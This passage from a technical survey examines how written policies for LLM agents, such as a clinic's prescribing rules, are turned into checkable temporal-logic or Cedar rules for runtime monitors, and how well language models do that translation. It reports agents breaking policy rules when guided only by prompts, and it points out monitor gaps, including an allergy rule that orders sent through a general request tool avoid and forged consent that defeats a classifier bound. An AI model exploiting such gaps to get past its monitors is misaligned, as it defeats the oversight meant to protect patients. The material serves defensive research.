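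Doshi and colleagues checked a small model of their agent with Alloy, a tool that searches all traces up to a fixed length. The search quickly found leaks in the model without the rules. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The check tested the rules on a model, not on a real agent, and it can't find a loss that nobody listed.

### Sentences that become rules

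To classify a requirement, a developer can look at which facts decide whether a run obeys it:

| Sentence in the clinic's policy | Facts it depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Every order states a dose, a route and a time." | The proposed call | Invariant |
| "Review allergies before ordering a drug." | Earlier calls | Ordering rule |
| "Nurses may look up records but not prescribe." | The caller | Access rule |
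| "Look up only what you need." | The purpose of the task | No exact rule |
| "Be tactful." | The meaning of the agent's words | No rule |
| "Never store patient data permanently." | How the software is built | A requirement on the system, not the agent |

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, counted the sentences on each side. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety. Of these, 61% had no stated policy, and another 24% had only goals such as refusing "anything unsafe". Only seven had rules that someone could check against a run. The researchers took the policies of two of these seven benchmarks, the airline policy of τ²-Bench (a successor to τ-bench) and the policy of CAR-bench (a test for voice assistants in cars). They added a medical policy for MedAgentBench, which had none.

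| Policy | Candidate rules | In scope | Enforceable by ordinary code |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 120 | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | 88 | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All | 226 | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Out-of-scope sentences included those that only gave information, requirements on the system as a whole, and medical rules that made no sense with the available tools.

The 74% is probably higher than a typical company would get. Hong and colleagues had to choose from the few benchmarks with checkable rules, and they asked a language model for "verifiable rules" when they created part of the medical policy. But they consider 74% a lower bound, because a better programmer might find ways to enforce more.

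Only five of the 93 enforceable rules needed temporal logic or tracking of where data came from, and most of the rest needed only a check on a call's arguments or on stored data. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that 90% of the instruction files in active agent projects contain rules about order, but they counted files with at least one such rule, whereas Hong and colleagues counted the rules themselves. Both findings can be true because a policy can consist mostly of invariants and still need one or two ordering rules.

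The rules that were hard to formalize fell into four groups. The first concerns tone, such as "be tactful". The second forbids the agent from making things up. The third sets the order of a conversation, such as asking for a customer's details before the details of the trip. A monitor over tool calls can't enforce that order because the questions aren't tool calls. The fourth requires common sense, such as a rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

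A developer can sometimes replace such a sentence with an exact one. For the last example, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". They call this a weaker rule, and it does allow the agent to offer compensation in conversation and then wait for the customer to type the word. But it is also stricter, because it blocks compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

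Mondl and colleagues treated "retrieve only what's needed" similarly. One of their Cedar rules for MedAgentBench denies any lookup that requests more than 50 records. They chose 50 because legitimate queries in the recorded runs usually requested ten or fewer. The limit is reasonable, but it isn't in the policy, and a physician reviewing a long illness might need more records.

### The medical policy of 88 rules

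Hong and colleagues automated most of the work on the medical policy to keep their own preferences out of it. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 rules from a description of the agent and its tools. An automated version of STPA, running on GPT-5, then produced 5,138 candidate requirements. The researchers drew a random 4% of these and had a model merge them into 77. They then drew 20 of the 77 at random, split those into single rules and removed duplicates, which left 38 rules and brought the total to 88.

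Random sampling is acceptable for a study of what code can enforce, but it would be a bad way to write a clinic's policy. The fifth step of the hazard analysis is to decide which losses matter, and a random sample can leave out a rule that prevents a death while keeping one about date formats.

The researchers coded 23 of the 34 enforceable rules. The benchmark already enforced one, and the other ten required medical knowledge they didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug. The omitted rules therefore include some similar to the clinic's R1. Such a rule is easy to write, but somebody qualified has to fill in the table of limits it uses.

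With the policy only in its prompt, GPT-5 broke at least one of the coded rules in 23% of MedAgentBench's ordinary tasks and in 62% of tasks designed to provoke violations. With the checks, it broke none. The design guarantees this, as with Agent-C, so the completion rate is more informative. GPT-5 completed 67% of the ordinary tasks with the checks and 59% without them. Hong and colleagues think the error messages helped it correct itself. However, an agent that wrote raw web requests, with no checks, completed 64%, and the difference between 64% and 67% could easily be chance.

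### Wider coverage or too much blocking

Mondl and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write Cedar policies from the same 88 rules, and another model transcribed further constraints from Hong and colleagues' code. Mondl and colleagues then replayed the recorded runs through the combined set. It blocked 167 (55.7%) of the 300 ordinary runs in which the hand-coded checks had been active. Because those checks were active, none of the 300 runs had broken the 23 coded rules.

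The new set covers rules that the old one left out. Its size is harder to judge, because Mondl and colleagues' files list the policy as 56 points instead of 88 rules, and the Cedar rules refer to 17 of these points. The share of blocked runs, which Mondl and colleagues take as a sign of wider coverage, is poor evidence of it. The Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs that tried to write to a record, and all 32 adversarial runs that did. A single rule forbidding every write would have blocked all of these runs, so the figures don't show that the Cedar rules can distinguish dangerous writes from harmless ones.

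Mondl and colleagues say that their system can't block a run that has no write, but their totals imply that 82 of the 167 blocked runs had none. One likely cause is a rule that denied 346 calls across the study. Under the written policy, the agent should stop after a tool error, report the failure and propose safe next steps. The Cedar version denies every call, including lookups, while a flag records that the last tool call failed. If only a successful call clears the flag, one failed lookup would disable a live agent for the rest of the session.

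Two other rules conflict when the agent orders a test. One, from the policy, forbids the priority "stat" (immediately) unless the user has asked for urgency. The other, from Hong and colleagues' code, forbids every priority except "stat". A routine order can therefore pass only if the agent leaves the priority blank. Cedar's search for contradictions wouldn't report this conflict, because an urgent order can satisfy both rules.

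The allergy rule has the opposite problem. It denied only three calls, while a rule requiring a standard drug code denied 63. Both apply to calls that order medication, so at least 60 such calls seem to have passed the allergy rule. The users may have confirmed the allergies, but the flag behind the rule depends on a word pattern that an unrelated remark can match. The rule also doesn't cover `post_request`, a general tool that the two confirmation rules do cover, so a drug order sent through that tool could avoid the allergy rule.

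The generated set is probably broader and too strict, though at least one important rule may be too lax. A replay can't settle this. Someone would have to run live agents under these rules, count the tasks completed safely, and have clinicians judge a sample of the denials.

### How well language models translate rules

A translation can be malformed, so that no program can read it, or it can be well formed but mean something different from the policy. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) gives the usual test for the second failure, which counts two temporal formulas as equivalent if exactly the same traces satisfy both. A program can check this. Two formulas can look quite different and still pass, as the past and future versions of R2 do.

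Three studies measured both kinds of failure. *Planetarium* (2024) tested translation into a language for planning problems, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested translation into linear temporal logic, and Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026, in *RAISE*) tested translation into Cedar.

| Model | Translation into | Well formed | Right meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | planning problems | 94.4% | 24.8% |
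| GPT-4o, with five examples | temporal logic | 78.2% | 14.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), with five examples | temporal logic | 79.8% | 15.4% |
| The NeuroNL2LTL system | temporal logic | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Cedar | 97.9% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Cedar | 100% | 30.7% |

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the whole field, and the main figure they cite is GPT-4o's 24.8% result. This is weak support because the model is old and the task was to describe toy puzzles such as stacking blocks. The Cedar results are better evidence because they come from recent models and concern real access rules.

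Zhou and colleagues give an example of a typical mistake. A company lets its finance managers pay invoices during business hours only. Each invoice needs approval, unless the manager is working on the company network. The correct condition is the first of these:

> hours ∧ (approved ∨ network)
>
> (hours ∧ approved) ∨ network

The second looks natural in Cedar, where a developer might write the exception as a separate `permit`. This version allows managers on the company network to issue payments at midnight. A clinic could make the same mistake with the rule "only after a clear check, and only within the limit unless a second physician approves". If the approval has its own `permit`, an approved prescription no longer needs the check.

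The one-third success rates count only policies that passed every check for their scenario. GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 71% of the checks. Some of the checks may also be wrong. A program called AutoCedar wrote them, and in a separate test about a tenth of the sets of checks it completed were wrong. Such errors could explain some of the failures but not a failure rate of two thirds.

Other tests give much higher figures. In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6-Luna write Cedar policies for 200 requirements, and 66% of the policies allowed exactly the same requests as the reference policy. For iTrust, a health-record system, the same model also had to invent the vocabulary, and its policy decided only 51 of 189 requests correctly. Its categories were too broad to preserve the distinctions the rules depended on. In *LTLGuard* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model,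 wrote the right temporal formula 78.6% of the time with examples and grammar checks, and 68.5% of the time without them.

The scoring method can affect reported accuracy as much as the model does. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that a set of generated access rules matched the human annotation exactly for 30% to 64% of sentences, but was faithful to the sentence in 95.7% of cases. An annotation records one reading of a sentence, and another may be just as good. No single percentage describes how well models translate policies, because the result depends on how difficult the sentences are, whether the model is given the vocabulary, and what counts as correct.

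Kamath and colleagues report that frontier models can also translate policies into Agent-C's language. One of their examples shows how many decisions such a translation involves. The shop's policy requires an identity check before any task. The corresponding rule restricts only the tool that opens an order, and it accepts only the email check, one of the two permitted. It also requires that the order belong to that customer, which is sensible but isn't in the policy sentence. Doshi and colleagues say that another system, ShieldAgent, extracts checkable rules from whole policy documents. Hong and colleagues don't count it as giving guarantees, because language models retrieve and execute the rules.

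### Tests that catch a wrong rule

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) sorts the errors in 450 formulas by six models into missing temporal operators, misused operators, wrong logical assumptions and badly formed predicates. Several of these errors can happen to R2. Suppose a model proposes four versions and the clinic tries each on four short traces:

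| Trace | Should be | G(prescribe → O check) | prescribe → O check | ¬prescribe U check | G(check → F prescribe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_patient`, `check_interactions`, `prescribe` | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| `get_patient`, `prescribe` | forbidden | forbidden | **allowed** | forbidden | **allowed** |
| `get_patient` | allowed | allowed | allowed | **forbidden** | allowed |
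| `get_patient`, `check_interactions` | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed | **forbidden** |

The bold entries are wrong verdicts. The second formula lacks G, so it applies only to the first call of the run. All four formulas pass the first test, the one a developer in a hurry would probably choose. The clinic needs examples of forbidden runs, runs that never use the tool, and runs where the agent checks and then rightly stops.

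*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) sets a similar standard for access rules. A generated policy counts as correct only if it compiles, passes a style check, allows the requests it should and refuses the rest.

A program can run two other tests without any examples. A vacuity test checks for rules that do nothing, such as one that every trace satisfies, and a contradiction test checks for rules that no trace satisfies. Both are worth running because they are automatic and a vacuous rule is dangerous, since every run passes it. But all four formulas above pass both tests because each allows some traces and forbids others.

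Passing these tests proves little about whether a formula is correct. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, 86.2% of the formulas were well formed, satisfiable and not trivial, but only 27.8% had the right meaning, so at most a third of those that passed were correct. An earlier project, Text2NGAC, measured this directly by planting errors in correct access policies and running five consistency tests, which caught 9.2% of the errors (*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*).

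Stronger tests compare the rule with a statement of what it should do. AutoCedar builds two such statements before it writes any policy. The floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and the ceiling is the largest set that it may allow. If P is the set of requests that the policy allows, the test is:

> floor ⊆ P ⊆ ceiling

A solver checks this for all possible requests and returns a counterexample if the check fails. If P denies a request inside the floor, the policy is too strict, and if P allows a request outside the ceiling, it is too loose. The language model gets the counterexample and the direction of the error, and tries again up to 20 times. A floor for the medical policy might require that a confirmed routine test order go through at routine priority, in which case the solver would have found the clash over "stat".

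AutoCedar relies on a reviewer to get the floor and ceiling right. A model breaks the written policy into small conditions, each linked to its source sentence, and the reviewer approves them one at a time. Where the text doesn't make clear whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the program prompts the reviewer to decide. The reviewer also approves the vocabulary, which matters because later checks can't detect a wrong choice there. For example, if the clinic records only that a user has the role "physician", no formula can express the rule that physicians may prescribe only to their own patients.

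With this procedure, 178 of the 200 policies (89%) matched the reference, compared with 66% for direct generation by the same model. Three runs didn't finish. The other 19 policies passed all their checks but were still wrong because the floor or ceiling was incorrect. In 17 of these, the floor included requests that the reference policy denied, so the finished policy was necessarily too permissive.

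The 89% may not carry over to a real clinic. A language model wrote the 200 requirements from structured lists of rules, and Vatsa and colleagues point out that this makes them clearer than ordinary documents. They also haven't yet tested the procedure with human reviewers.

### Predicates that need judgment

Some rules have a clear form but an unclear predicate. "Before sharing a patient's file, the agent must have the patient's consent" is a standard ordering rule, but a program can't easily tell whether "I suppose so" is consent. Matching word patterns, as Mondl and colleagues do, produces a definite result, but it may be wrong. Where practical, it is safer to replace the judgment with an action. In one of Hong and colleagues' simple measures, the program itself shows the user what is about to happen and waits for a fixed reply. The clinic would then record something like "patient 17 pressed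 Agree for this recipient", and the monitor would check only that record.

Some predicates concern free text, such as "this message reveals a diagnosis". A classifier can estimate the probability that such a predicate is true, but a monitor needs a yes or a no. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how setting a threshold for each message can fail. Suppose that a call to an outside service depends on two messages, which are sensitive with probabilities 0.45 and 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor treats both as harmless and allows the call. But if the two probabilities are independent, the chance that at least one message is sensitive is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59, which is above the threshold.

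Independence is itself a risky assumption, because a classifier that misses a diagnosis in one message may miss it in the next for the same reason. Without that assumption, the probabilities q₁, …, qₙ of the single events still limit the probability that at least one of them happens:

> max(q₁, …, qₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, q₁ + … + qₙ)

Here the result lies between 0.45 and 0.70. A cautious monitor uses 0.70.

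The same reasoning applies to a tool that removes private details from messages. The developer tests it on examples with known answers and calculates an upper limit on its failure rate. If the tool makes no mistakes in 100 trials, the limit at 95% confidence is about 3%. If the clinic agent then sends ten messages through it, each message passes a 5% threshold, but the chance of at least one leak could be as high as 30%. If the clinic accepts a total risk of 10% per run, the monitor has to stop the agent before it sends a fourth message.

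Real policies combine such facts with "and", "or" and "not" over many steps, so simple addition isn't enough. Solko-Breslin and colleagues write the rules in Datalog and look for the worst case among all the ways the facts could be correlated. The number of combinations doubles with every uncertain fact, so the exact calculation is too slow for a live monitor. Their faster version tracks only single facts and pairs. If the failure rates are right, its bound never underestimates the risk, but it may be too high, which can lead the monitor to block harmless calls. In tests that include agents handling sensitive files, they report a better balance of security and useful work than earlier methods.

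Those failure rates are hard to obtain for consent, because testing a classifier requires examples with known answers, and people may disagree about whether "I suppose so" counts as consent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that an attacker can't make the classifier fail more often than it did in testing. A forged letter stating that patient 17 has already agreed could violate that assumption, so the clinic could use the bound for honest mistakes but not for forged consent.
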